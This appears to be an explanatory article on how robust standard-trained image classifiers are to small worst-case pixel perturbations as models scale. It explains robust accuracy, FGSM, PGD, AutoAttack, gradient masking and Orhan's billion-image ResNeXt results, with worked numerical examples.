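# Worst-case perturbation robustness of standard-trained image classifiers across model scale

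## Small perturbations, hard natural photographs and model scale

Worst-case perturbation robustness is how well an image classifier keeps giving the right label after someone alters a photograph's pixels by a small, fixed amount in the most damaging way. Classifiers trained in the ordinary way have almost none. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, credit Szegedy and colleagues with first showing this weakness in deep neural networks, in 2014: the altered photograph looks the same to a person, but the network's answer changes. Since then, some networks have grown from tens of millions of parameters to billions, and the largest training sets from about a million images to billions. This growth has brought large gains on difficult natural photographs but very little gain on altered ones, at the sizes of alteration that researchers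 normally test.

### Classifiers, standard training and ImageNet accuracy

An image classifier takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list. Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, describes a colour photograph as an array of numbers with a height, a width and three colour channels, where each entry in the usual 8-bit format is a whole number from 0 to 255. One step on that scale is a gray level. A photograph 224 pixels on a side, a common input size, has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. The classifier passes them through many layers of arithmetic to compute a probability for each label, then returns the most probable one.

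The arithmetic depends on the classifier's parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Standard training means choosing the parameters θ so as to make the average loss over the training images as small as possible:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(\theta, x_i, y_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is a training image, $y_i$ its correct label and $L$ the loss, usually cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct label. The loss is 0.11 when that probability is 0.9, 0.69 when it is 0.5, and 4.6 when it is 0.01. Engineers minimise the loss rather than the number of mistakes because the loss changes smoothly with the parameters, so its gradient shows which way to adjust them. The number of mistakes usually stays the same when a parameter changes slightly.

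In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) describe the goal of standard training as minimising the expected loss over all images the classifier might encounter, of which the training set is a sample. They observe that minimising the average loss on that sample has been very successful at producing accurate classifiers but often fails to produce ones that withstand deliberately chosen changes to the input.

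In standard training, practitioners routinely crop and flip images, shift their colours, or blend two images and their labels into one (Mixup). They may also pretrain the network on a larger dataset before fitting it to the task. All of this counts as standard training because the changes are random or follow a fixed recipe, and none are computed to fool the model.

The usual yardstick is ImageNet. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, describe the benchmark: 1,000 classes, 1,281,167 training images, and 50,000 validation images, fifty for each class. Each image carries one correct label. Some of the distinctions are fine ones, since 120 of the classes are breeds of dog. Ordinary accuracy of a classifier $f$ is the share of the $N$ test images that it labels correctly:

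$$\mathrm{Acc}(f) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i) = y_i]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement inside the brackets is true and 0 when it is false. This measure is top-1 accuracy, which is what "accuracy" means below. The survey *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025) also describes the more lenient top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the true label is among the classifier's five most confident answers. On the validation set, one percentage point is 500 photographs, and random guessing would score 0.1%. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, a standard-trained ResNet-50, long the default classifier in vision research, scored 75.9%, and the best model scored 86.6%.

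ImageNet's validation photographs came from the same kind of image search and human checking as its training photographs. High ImageNet accuracy is therefore evidence that a classifier will do well on similar photographs, which is why researchers looked for harder ones.

### Photographs altered within a budget

One way to make a hard input is to change the pixel values of a photograph that the classifier labels correctly. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change allowed to any single value. If δ is the list of changes, then $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$, where the L-infinity norm $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest absolute entry in the list. Researchers write budgets in 255ths because their software rescales pixel values from the range 0 to 255 to the range 0 to 1. A budget of 4/255 therefore allows a change of up to four gray levels, so a pixel value of 120 can end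 up anywhere from 116 to 124.

| Budget | Values that a 120 may become | Largest change as a share of the full range |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 119 to 121 | 0.4% |
| 4/255 | 116 to 124 | 1.6% |
| 8/255 | 112 to 128 | 3.1% |

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) uses perturbation budgets of 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes. These budgets come from earlier work, where they were chosen so that any perturbation within them should leave the true label unchanged. For example, a whippet is still clearly recognizable in a photograph after every pixel value changes by four levels.

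The budget limits each number separately, and there are a great many numbers. Even at 1/255, and even if every value has to stay whole, each of the 150,528 entries can go down one, stay put or go up one. That gives roughly $3^{150{,}528}$, or about $10^{71{,}820}$, permitted versions of a single photograph (slightly fewer if some values already sit at 0 or 255). Robust accuracy counts the photograph as correct only if the classifier gets all of them right:

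$$\mathrm{RobustAcc}_\varepsilon(f) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i + \delta) = y_i]$$

This is the formula for ordinary accuracy with a minimum inside the sum. Both formulas average over photographs, but robust accuracy takes the worst outcome among all the allowed changes to each photograph. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 999,999 out of a million altered copies of one photograph. Its average accuracy over the copies is 99.9999%, but the minimum is 0, so the photograph counts as a failure. A classifier can therefore be almost unaffected by random noise of a given size and still have a robust accuracy of zero at that size.

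Robust accuracy can never exceed ordinary accuracy on the same images, because leaving an image unchanged is always within the budget. It also cannot rise as the budget grows, because every change allowed at 1/255 is also allowed at 4/255.

Nobody can check $10^{71{,}820}$ images, and Croce and colleagues point out that computing the exact robust accuracy is NP-hard (intractable in the worst case) even for very small networks. Researchers instead run an attack, which is a search for a harmful change. The strongest attacks use the gradients of the target model itself. If the attack succeeds, the photograph is certainly a failure, but if it does not, a harmful change may still exist. Every robust accuracy measured this way is therefore an upper bound on the true one, and a weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is. Other methods can prove lower bounds, but these are often far too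 low for networks that were not trained with the proof method in mind.

Adversarial training is the contrast case: it replaces each training image with a version that an attack has altered, within a chosen budget, to raise the current model's loss as far as possible, and then updates the parameters on the altered version. In the notation of Mądry and colleagues, it puts a maximum over δ inside the average that standard training minimises:

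$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

On the public RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a standard-trained WideResNet-28-10, a widened relative of ResNet-50, has 94.78% ordinary accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy. The best adversarially trained network of the same design on the list has 92.16% ordinary accuracy and 67.73% robust accuracy. It was also trained on 20 million extra synthetic images, so adversarial training may not account for the whole difference, but the network's size clearly does not explain the standard-trained network's 0.0%.

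### Photographs that a classifier got wrong

The other kind of hard input is an unaltered photograph. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 photographs of things in 200 ImageNet classes, chosen because ResNet-50 classifiers had failed on them. This procedure is called adversarial filtering. The photographs are hard because of what they show. For example, classifiers labelled a swimming alligator variously as a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that people classify about 90% of the set correctly.

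Accuracy on ImageNet-A is ordinary accuracy on a different set of photographs, calculated without taking the minimum over perturbations. A classifier with 60% accuracy on ImageNet-A has correctly classified 4,500 difficult photographs, each tested once. To reach 60% robust accuracy at 4/255 on the ImageNet validation set, it would have to correctly classify 30,000 mostly easy photographs and every permitted perturbation of each. Both tests are described as "adversarial", but in ImageNet-A the word refers to how Hendrycks and colleagues chose the photographs.

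### What "scale" refers to

Four families of network account for most of the evidence on larger models. The parameter counts are those in Liu and colleagues.

- ResNet is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image, with shortcut connections that add each block's input to its output. ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 have 24, 42 and 57 million parameters.
- ConvNeXt is a newer convolutional network that cuts the input into patches and uses larger filters, with fewer activation and normalisation layers. Its small, base and large versions have 48, 84 and 189 million.
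- The Vision Transformer, or ViT, also cuts the image into square patches and relates every patch to every other through an operation called self-attention. Its three sizes have 21, 83 and 290 million.
- The Swin Transformer applies self-attention within small windows and merges neighbouring patches in stages, so that later layers work on a coarser grid. Its three sizes have 47, 84 and 187 million.

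A classifier may be called "larger" or "scaled-up" because it has more parameters, because it takes higher-resolution input (for example, 384 pixels on a side instead of 224), or because it was trained on more images with the same number of parameters. The standard ImageNet training set has 1.28 million images. ImageNet-21K, a common choice for pretraining, has about 14 million in some 21,000 classes, and collections gathered from the web can contain billions.

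Parameter count and training data interact, so it is risky to credit a gain to one without holding the other fixed. In the ViT results reported by Liu and colleagues, the base model trained on ImageNet alone scored 75.8% on the validation set, and the large model, with more than three times as many parameters, scored 75.2%. After pretraining on ImageNet-21K, they scored 84.6% and 85.8%. Someone who saw only the first pair would conclude that extra parameters don't help. Comparing the base model trained on ImageNet alone with the pretrained large model would credit the parameters with a ten-point gain that comes mostly from the data.

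Croce and colleagues apply the same L-infinity limit of 4/255 to every ImageNet model, whatever its input size, on the grounds that the limit constrains each input value independently. That is a reasonable convention, but a 384×384 image has 442,368 values, nearly three times as many as a 224×224 image, so an attacker of a high-resolution model can change more values under the same limit.

Published comparisons often change all of these at once. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compares 36 vision models and reports a correlation of 0.59 between model size and training set size. Going from its ResNet-50 to one of the largest SigLIP models, which Google trained on pairs of images and captions, multiplies the parameters by 34 and the training images by about 18,000. It also raises the resolution and changes the training objective.

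Their own analysis shows the effect of the overlap between model size and training-set size. They measured attack success rate, the share of initially correct images that an attack turns into errors. When they fit training-set size alone, a tenfold increase in images went with a drop of 3.2 percentage points. When the fit also included model size, the drop attributable to data shrank to about 0.5 points, while the effect of a tenfold larger model barely changed, from 13.4 points to 12.5. The attacks were visible alterations such as geometric masks and colour shifts, with no limit on their size. These slopes are therefore no guide to robustness against changes of a few gray levels, though the same statistical problem applies there.

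The Zimmerli list includes some cleaner comparisons. Four versions of DINOv2, a model trained without labels, range from 22.8 million to 1.14 billion parameters and were all trained on the same 142 million images. Six other models share one 427.6-million-parameter design and were trained on 400 million to 2.5 billion images, but their training sets also differ in how carefully their makers filtered them.

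Pretraining is another way to add training images without changing a model's design, and its effect on accuracy for hard natural photographs differs from its effect on robustness to small perturbations. Liu and colleagues compared the base-size Swin Transformer with and without pretraining on ImageNet-21K. Pretraining raised its accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of hard natural photographs, from 35.8% to 51.8%. They also found that pretraining made Swin models less robust to small worst-case perturbations and ViT models somewhat more robust. Standard-trained models of every family remained far less robust than adversarially trained ones.

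## How worst-case accuracy is measured and how weak attacks inflate it

Researchers estimate robust accuracy by searching for perturbations that cause misclassification, so a weak search makes the estimate too high. Many published gains in robustness shrank or disappeared under stronger attacks, including one from training standard classifiers on far more images.

### One gradient step

Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's parameters, while an attack keeps the parameters fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the pixel values. Each entry in this gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as one pixel value increases. A search that uses the target model's own gradients is a white-box attack.

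The simplest is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Every pixel value moves by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss. The size of each gradient entry doesn't matter because the budget limits each value separately. Even a move that raises the loss only slightly doesn't reduce how far the other values can move.

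FGSM is the best possible attack on a linear classifier with two labels. If the score is a weighted sum of $n$ pixel values and the average size of a weight is $m$, FGSM shifts the score by $\varepsilon m n$, the most that any change within the budget can. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s, and the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at a budget of a quarter of the pixel range, which is large but leaves the digits readable. They also changed how GoogLeNet, a deep network, classified an ImageNet photograph, using a perturbation of about one gray level.

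Deep networks are not linear, so FGSM's perturbation is an extrapolation from the slope at a single point. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out that FGSM's inventors designed it to be fast rather than optimal.

### Many smaller steps

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, recomputes the gradient as it goes. In the version that Mądry and colleagues popularised, one update is

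$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the projection back onto the budget. A full run goes like this:

1. Add a random number between −ε and +ε to every pixel value.
2. Compute the gradient at the current image and move every value by α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Return any value that is now more than ε from its original to the edge of the allowed range.
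4. Clip anything below 0 or above 255, so that the result is still an image.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

Researchers usually run this attack from several random starts and count the image as a failure if any run fools the classifier. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, used a typical configuration of three starts, each with 20 steps of size ε/4. The steps in each run total 5ε, enough to cross the 2ε-wide allowed range two and a half times.

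Mądry and colleagues found some evidence that PGD was close to the strongest possible gradient-based attack. They started it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images, and the final losses clustered tightly although the end points were far apart. They conjectured that no attack limited to gradients would find points with much higher loss, but acknowledged that a few isolated ones might exist and that such a search would rarely find them.

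### A PGD run on two pixels

Take an image of two pixels with gray levels 120 and 200, a budget of four gray levels, and a classifier that chooses between two labels. Let $u$ and $v$ be the changes to the two pixels. Suppose that the margin, which is the score of the correct label minus the score of the wrong one, is

$$m(u,v) = 5 - u - 0.5v + 0.4uv$$

The classifier is right as long as the margin is positive, and raising the loss lowers the margin. The margin's slope is $-1 + 0.4v$ with respect to the first pixel and $-0.5 + 0.4u$ with respect to the second. Both slopes are negative at the original image, so FGSM raises both pixels by four levels, to 124 and 204. The product term then adds 6.4 and the margin is 5.4, so the attack has made the classifier slightly more confident in the right answer.

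PGD with a step of one gray level does better. Suppose the random start is (+1, −1).

| Step | Pixel values | Change (u, v) | Margin | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 121, 199 | +1, −1 | 4.1 | up, up |
| 1 | 122, 200 | +2, 0 | 3.0 | up, down |
| 2 | 123, 199 | +3, −1 | 1.3 | up, down |
| 3 | 124, 198 | +4, −2 | −1.2 | up (over budget), down |
| 4 | 124, 197 | +4, −3 | −2.3 | up (over budget), down |
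| 5 | 124, 196 | +4, −4 | −3.4 | none left |

After the first step, the slope in the second pixel changes sign, so the attack reverses direction there, which a single-step attack can't do. The classifier is wrong from step 3 onwards. In step 4, the update would move the first pixel to 125, and the projection returns it to 124.

From a different random start, (−1, +2), the same procedure ends at (−4, +4), where the margin is 0.6 and no permitted step lowers it. A researcher who ran PGD only from this start would wrongly record the image as robust at four gray levels.

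This makes a measured robust accuracy only an upper bound on the true value. More steps, more starts and more kinds of attack can lower it towards the true value but never below. Reports of failure are therefore much safer evidence than reports of robustness. A measured 0.0% is exact for the images tested, but if the measured value is 40%, the true value could be anywhere from 0% to 40%.

### Confident classifiers and vanishing gradients

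An attack can also fail because the gradient contains no usable information, a problem known as gradient masking. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from one machine learning conference and found that seven relied on a form of gradient masking. New attacks designed to work around it could get past such defences.

Masking doesn't require a deliberate defence, because a very confident classifier can produce it by accident. The last layer of a classifier outputs one raw score, or logit, per label, and the softmax function turns logits $z_i$ into probabilities $p_i = e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the image is

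$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\,\big(\nabla_x z_i - \nabla_x z_y\big)$$

Each term of the gradient contains the probability of a wrong label, $p_i$, which shrinks to zero as the probability of the correct label, $p_y$, approaches 1. With two labels and a gap of 20 between the logits, $p_i$ is about 2 × 10⁻⁹. FGSM and PGD use only the gradient's sign, so a tiny gradient would do no harm in exact arithmetic. But computers usually store these numbers in 32 bits, where $p_i$ rounds to zero once the gap passes about 100. The gradient and its sign are then zero everywhere, so the attack stays where it started.

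Multiplying a classifier's logits by 100 changes none of its decisions, so its true robustness stays the same, but the scaling can make PGD fail. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran 100 steps of PGD on a published CIFAR-10 defence and found that almost every gradient entry was zero. When they divided the logits by a constant before computing the loss, the same attack gave a far more accurate estimate of robustness.

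Another remedy is a loss built on the margin. The CW loss, named after Carlini and Wagner, is the highest wrong logit minus the correct one, so it is positive exactly when the classifier is wrong. Croce and Hein proposed the difference of logits ratio, or DLR, which divides this by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits:

$$\mathrm{CW} = -z_y + \max_{i\neq y} z_i \qquad\qquad \mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

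Here $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. For a classifier with three labels, the losses change as follows when the logits grow.

| Loss | Logits 12, 7, 2 | Logits 1200, 700, 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.0068 | 0 after rounding |
| CW | −5 | −500 |
| DLR | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Croce and Hein compared the three losses on 43 robustly trained models, using their improved version of PGD. Average robust accuracy was 54.0% with cross-entropy, 49.5% with CW and 48.5% with DLR. Some models had much larger gaps. One CIFAR-10 model with 93.5% ordinary accuracy had 89.5% under the cross-entropy attack and 0.0% under a version of DLR aimed at specific wrong labels. *Neural Uncertainty Principle* (2026) described a training method that produced strong resistance to standard gradient attacks but almost none to the DLR attack.

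Ordinary training recipes may cause mild gradient masking. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) found that label smoothing, which replaces the target probability of 1 with a slightly lower value, can mask gradients and inflate measured robustness. That experiment used adversarial training, but recent standard-trained networks such as ConvNeXt and Swin also use label smoothing, so measuring their robustness requires attacks that don't depend on cross-entropy alone.

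### AutoAttack

PGD leaves the researcher to choose a step size, a number of steps, a loss and a number of restarts, and a poor choice makes the model look better. Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to remove those choices. It consists of four attacks with settings that are the same for every model:

- Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, for 100 steps.
- Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss, for 100 steps towards each of the nine wrong labels with the highest scores.
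- FAB, the fast adaptive boundary attack, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error. It also aims at nine wrong labels in turn.
- Square Attack, a random search with up to 5,000 queries that looks only at the model's output scores and never uses a gradient.

Auto-PGD adjusts its step size automatically. It starts with steps of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole allowed range, and checks its progress at set points, first after 22 of the 100 steps. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, it halves the step size and returns to the image with the highest loss so far. It does the same if the last check left the step size unchanged and the highest loss hasn't increased since. Each update also gives a quarter of its weight to the previous change to the image.

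The two-pixel classifier above shows why this helps. Starting from (+1, +2), PGD with a fixed step of one gray level alternates forever between that point and (+2, +3). With a step of half a gray level, it reaches a misclassified image in eight steps.

AutoAttack includes FAB and Square Attack for cases where Auto-PGD fails. On ImageNet, FAB has to target particular labels because the untargeted version computes a gradient for every label at each step, which takes too much computation with 1,000 labels. According to Croce and colleagues, AutoAttack runs its four attacks in sequence and gives each one only the images that survived the previous attacks. An image counts as correctly classified only if it survives all four.

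Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models whose output involves no randomness. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for all but one. The reduction was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. For the one ImageNet model they tested at 4/255, which was adversarially trained, the original paper reported 33.4%. Of AutoAttack's four attacks, Square Attack left 46.8%, cross-entropy Auto-PGD 31.0%, FAB 28.4% and targeted DLR 27.7%, and all four together left 27.6%. Even the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues, which had withstood many evaluations, fell from 47.0% to 44.0%.

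Accuracy under a decent PGD attack can still be much higher than under AutoAttack. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports 51.3% for one CIFAR-10 model under 50-step PGD and 42.4% under AutoAttack, both at 8/255. The choice of attack can also change comparisons between training setups. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) measured robustness with a mix of FGSM and PGD and found that two training setups improved it, but neither made any difference under AutoAttack.

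### Robustness curves

Robust accuracy at 4/255 can't distinguish two models that both score zero there. A robustness curve plots robust accuracy against the perturbation budget. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) used these curves to compare models, and Liu and colleagues built their benchmark around them.

The calculation uses the minimum perturbation, the smallest budget at which an attack makes the model misclassify a given image. For an attack that takes a fixed budget, such as PGD, researchers find it by binary search. In the two-pixel example, the worst perturbation within a budget of 2 gray levels leaves a margin of 2.4, so the model still classifies the image correctly. At 3 the margin is −0.1, so the model misclassifies it. The search then tries 2.5, where the margin is 1.25, and 2.75, where it is 0.6. The minimum therefore lies between 2.75 and 3, and a few more halvings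 give 2.97. Attacks such as FAB look for the minimum directly, without a binary search.

If $d(x_i)$ is the minimum perturbation that the attack finds for image $i$, with $d(x_i) = 0$ for an image that the model gets wrong to begin with, the curve is

$$\rho(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[d(x_i) > \varepsilon]$$

Worst-case accuracy equals ordinary accuracy at a budget of zero and can only fall as the budget grows. A weak attack overestimates minimum perturbations, which shifts the curve of accuracy against budget upwards. In the example, an attack that searched only towards the (−, +) corner would put the minimum at 4.2 gray levels instead of 2.97, and would count the image as robust at 4/255.

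Accuracy curves for different models can cross, so their ranking can depend on the perturbation budget. Liu and colleagues attribute a disagreement about whether transformers are more robust than convolutional networks to the two sides testing at different budgets. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) found that moving away from the standard L-infinity budget shifted all ten of the RobustBench ImageNet models they tested by at least two places in the ranking. They also object that AutoAttack doesn't show how far its estimate is from the true worst case, so a high score could mean that the model is robust or that the attack works badly on it. They instead use a larger pool of attacks that search for minimum perturbations, and select a combination to fit a given amount of computing. Under the L-infinity norm, this matched or beat AutoAttack on 10 of the 13 models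 they held out for testing.

### Checks that expose a weak attack

Several tests can reveal a faulty evaluation even when the true robust accuracy is unknown. The most basic is to give the attack more steps and more random starts. If robust accuracy keeps falling, the earlier search was incomplete and its figure was too high.

An iterative attack should also reduce accuracy more than a single-step attack. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) says that if the single step reduces accuracy more, the iterative attack is probably incorrect. Liu and colleagues published such a result for XCiT-L, an adversarially trained transformer, with 55.7% accuracy under single-step FGSM and 57.1% under 100-step PGD. AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 49.6%, so the PGD figure overstated worst-case accuracy by at least 7.5 points.

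Another check is to enlarge the perturbation budget and see whether accuracy falls to zero. At 128/255, an attacker can turn any photograph into the same uniform gray image, and a classifier can give that image only one label. At 255/255, the attacker can replace the photograph with any other image, so accuracy must be zero for any classifier that uses more than one label. If measured accuracy levels off above zero, the attack is broken.

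A gradient-free attack should do worse than a white-box one because it has less information. When it does better, the gradients are probably misleading. In the AutoAttack tests, one CIFAR-10 defence had 79.3% accuracy on unperturbed images and the same accuracy under FAB. Its accuracy fell to 32.3% under targeted DLR and 20.4% under Square Attack, and Croce and colleagues reduced it to 7.4% by running Square Attack with 30 random starts instead of one. The paper that introduced the defence had reported 52.4%. Because of this case, AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks have finished.

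*Towards Achieving Adversarial Robustness by Enforcing Feature Consistency Across Bit Planes* (2020), for example, goes through a list of such checks to rule out gradient masking. Passing them is weaker evidence than failing them. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, argue that the usual five-point list doesn't cover every kind of masking, and that researchers who treat it as conclusive can still overestimate a model's robustness. They studied defences that add random noise to the network.

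### Orhan's billion-image classifiers

The clearest example for standard-trained models is Orhan (2019), *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models*. ResNeXt is a variant of ResNet that splits each block into parallel paths. Orhan compared a ResNeXt-101 trained on ImageNet alone with four ResNeXt-101 models of increasing width that Facebook had released, the largest with 829 million parameters. These four were pretrained on about a billion Instagram images with noisy labels and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. The narrowest has the same architecture as the ImageNet-only model, so the difference between those two comes from the training data.

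The study defined the budget in an unusual way, as the largest change to any pixel value divided by the largest pixel value in the image. At its main setting of 0.06, pixel values in a photograph that contains a fully white pixel can change by up to 0.06 × 255, or about 15 gray levels, nearly four times the usual ImageNet budget. In a dark photograph whose brightest value is 128, the limit is under 8. Because the limit varies between photographs, the results don't correspond exactly to any column in a standard benchmark.

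All figures below are percentages of images classified correctly. The three attack columns use the 0.06 budget. Orhan computed the transferred perturbations on a separate, smaller ResNeXt-50, then tested the five models on the altered images.

| Model (width) | Pretraining images | Unaltered | Transferred | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 50 steps | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | none | 79.3 | 69.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.2 |
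| 8 | about 1 billion | 82.2 | 78.3 | 34.4 | 0.1 | 45.4 |
| 16 | about 1 billion | 84.2 | 80.7 | 40.7 | 0.3 | 53.1 |
| 32 | about 1 billion | 85.1 | 82.0 | 30.6 | 0.1 | 58.1 |
| 48 | about 1 billion | 85.4 | 82.6 | 29.7 | 0.0 | 61.0 |

Under a ten-step attack, the ImageNet-only model had 0% accuracy, while the same architecture trained with a billion extra images had 34.4%. One earlier adversarial training method had 27.9% under the same kind of test. If the study had stopped at ten steps, it would have been strong evidence that data alone makes classifiers robust. Orhan noted that the ten-step result fitted a theory linking robustness to ordinary image corruption with robustness to worst-case changes, and that both had improved in these models.

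With 50 steps the gain disappeared, and none of the four pretrained models kept more than 0.3% accuracy. An adversarially trained ResNet-152, included for comparison, fell only from 55.7% to 47.9%.

The step size may explain why ten steps were too few. Each step changed a pixel by about two gray levels, so a pixel needed seven or eight steps to reach the edge of the 15-level budget, which left little room for changes of direction. The same loss and the same kind of gradient succeeded with more steps, so the pretrained models' gradients did contain the necessary information. At this budget, the extra data seems only to have made harmful perturbations slower to find, since they still existed for nearly every photograph. Because all five models are at or near zero accuracy after 50 steps, the table can't show whether they differ at budgets of one or two gray levels.

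Even the ten-step gain peaked at width 16 and then fell, whereas the other measures of accuracy kept rising with model size. On ImageNet-A, training on a billion images raised the narrowest architecture's accuracy from 10.2% to 45.4%, and greater width raised it to 61.0%. The models also improved on ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, noise and fog, to the validation photographs. Their error there, relative to an older network called AlexNet, fell from 66.6% to 45.7%. Accuracy under transferred perturbations rose from 69.9% to 82.6%, although these perturbations were computed against other models.

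Two further experiments supported Orhan's conclusion that the models weren't truly robust. The first altered an image to maximise the activation of one unit near the network's output. In adversarially trained models this produces recognisable shapes, but in the Instagram models the result looked almost identical to the starting image. The second used pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. The largest Instagram model classified these by shape 42.8% of the time, compared with 25.9% for the ImageNet-only model and 95.9% for people.

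### What current practice requires

AutoAttack remains the usual minimum, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes it as the standard tool behind RobustBench. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarises the wider recommendations as designing attacks for the specific model, using several different kinds, and verifying that they have converged. It applies AutoAttack at a range of budgets to 1,024 validation images. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) likewise reports results at 1, 2, 4 and 8/255. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) studies how comparisons between models change as the budget grows, and warns that poorly chosen attack settings can substantially inflate measured robustness.

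The attack software needs testing too. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) attribute many unreliable results to unverified implementations and to comparisons that gave attacks unequal amounts of computing. Their AttackBench ranks existing implementations under equal conditions.

RobustBench accepts only models for which AutoAttack is likely to work. A model must have gradients that are generally not zero, give the same output for the same input, and not run an optimisation procedure while classifying. Submitters must also provide a public paper and the trained parameters so that the organisers can repeat the evaluation. The organisers mark results they couldn't repeat as unverified and publish any lower accuracy that another attack achieves. Ordinary standard-trained classifiers meet all three technical conditions, which makes them easier to evaluate than most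 defences.

Shortcuts are common because a full evaluation takes a lot of computation. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) left out FAB, cut the steps from 100 to 40, and used a quarter of the test images. Its scores were about 0.5 points higher than those on the RobustBench leaderboard. A gap that size is harmless when models differ by ten points, but would matter when a standard-trained model's entire robust accuracy is a point or two.

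Sample size limits the precision of these measurements. Liu and colleagues used 1,000 random validation images for their white-box tests. With that many images, a measured robust accuracy of 50% has a margin of error of about three percentage points. If none of the 1,000 images survives an attack, the survival rate under the same attack on the full validation set is very probably below 0.3%.

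## Robust accuracy of standard-trained models from small to large

Model size makes a visible difference to the robust accuracy of standard-trained classifiers only at small perturbation budgets. At the usual test budgets of four and eight gray levels, and above them, classifiers of every size tested score close to zero. At one gray level, most still label between 2% and 25% of photographs correctly, and larger models usually get a few more right than smaller ones. The one-gray-level figures are probably too high, because they come from an attack much weaker than AutoAttack.

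### Four gray levels and above

On the RobustBench leaderboard, a standard-trained WideResNet-28-10 has 0.0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation size of 8/255. Four published defences on the same leaderboard have robust accuracy between 0.00% and 1.35%, although their accuracy on unperturbed images is between 89% and 94%.

Croce and colleagues found that the standard-trained network had 0.00% robust accuracy under the L2 norm as well as the L-infinity norm. The L2 norm limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and their budget was 0.5, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. An attack that spread its changes evenly over the 3,072 values (32 × 32 × 3) in a CIFAR-10 image could move each value by 0.5/√3072, or about 2.3 gray levels. The best L2-robust model of the time had 82.32% robust accuracy and slightly higher ordinary accuracy than the standard-trained network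 (95.74% against 94.78%). The standard-trained network also had 0% robust accuracy on other image sets with the same ten classes, including a newer test set and a set of corrupted images.

Liu and colleagues' ImageNet benchmark, ARES-Bench, covers 25 architectures, from a DenseNet with 8 million parameters to a Vision Transformer with 290 million. Its 55 models come from training these architectures in up to four ways: on ImageNet alone, with pretraining on ImageNet-21K, with self-supervised pretraining (which uses no labels), and with adversarial training. Liu and colleagues plotted a robustness curve for each model, using AutoAttack on 1,000 validation images.

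For standard-trained models they published only plots, so exact scores at 4/255 are not available. They found little connection between size and robustness, since the curves for small and large models within each family lie very close together. They attributed this to the poor robustness of all standard-trained models, which leaves little room for differences.

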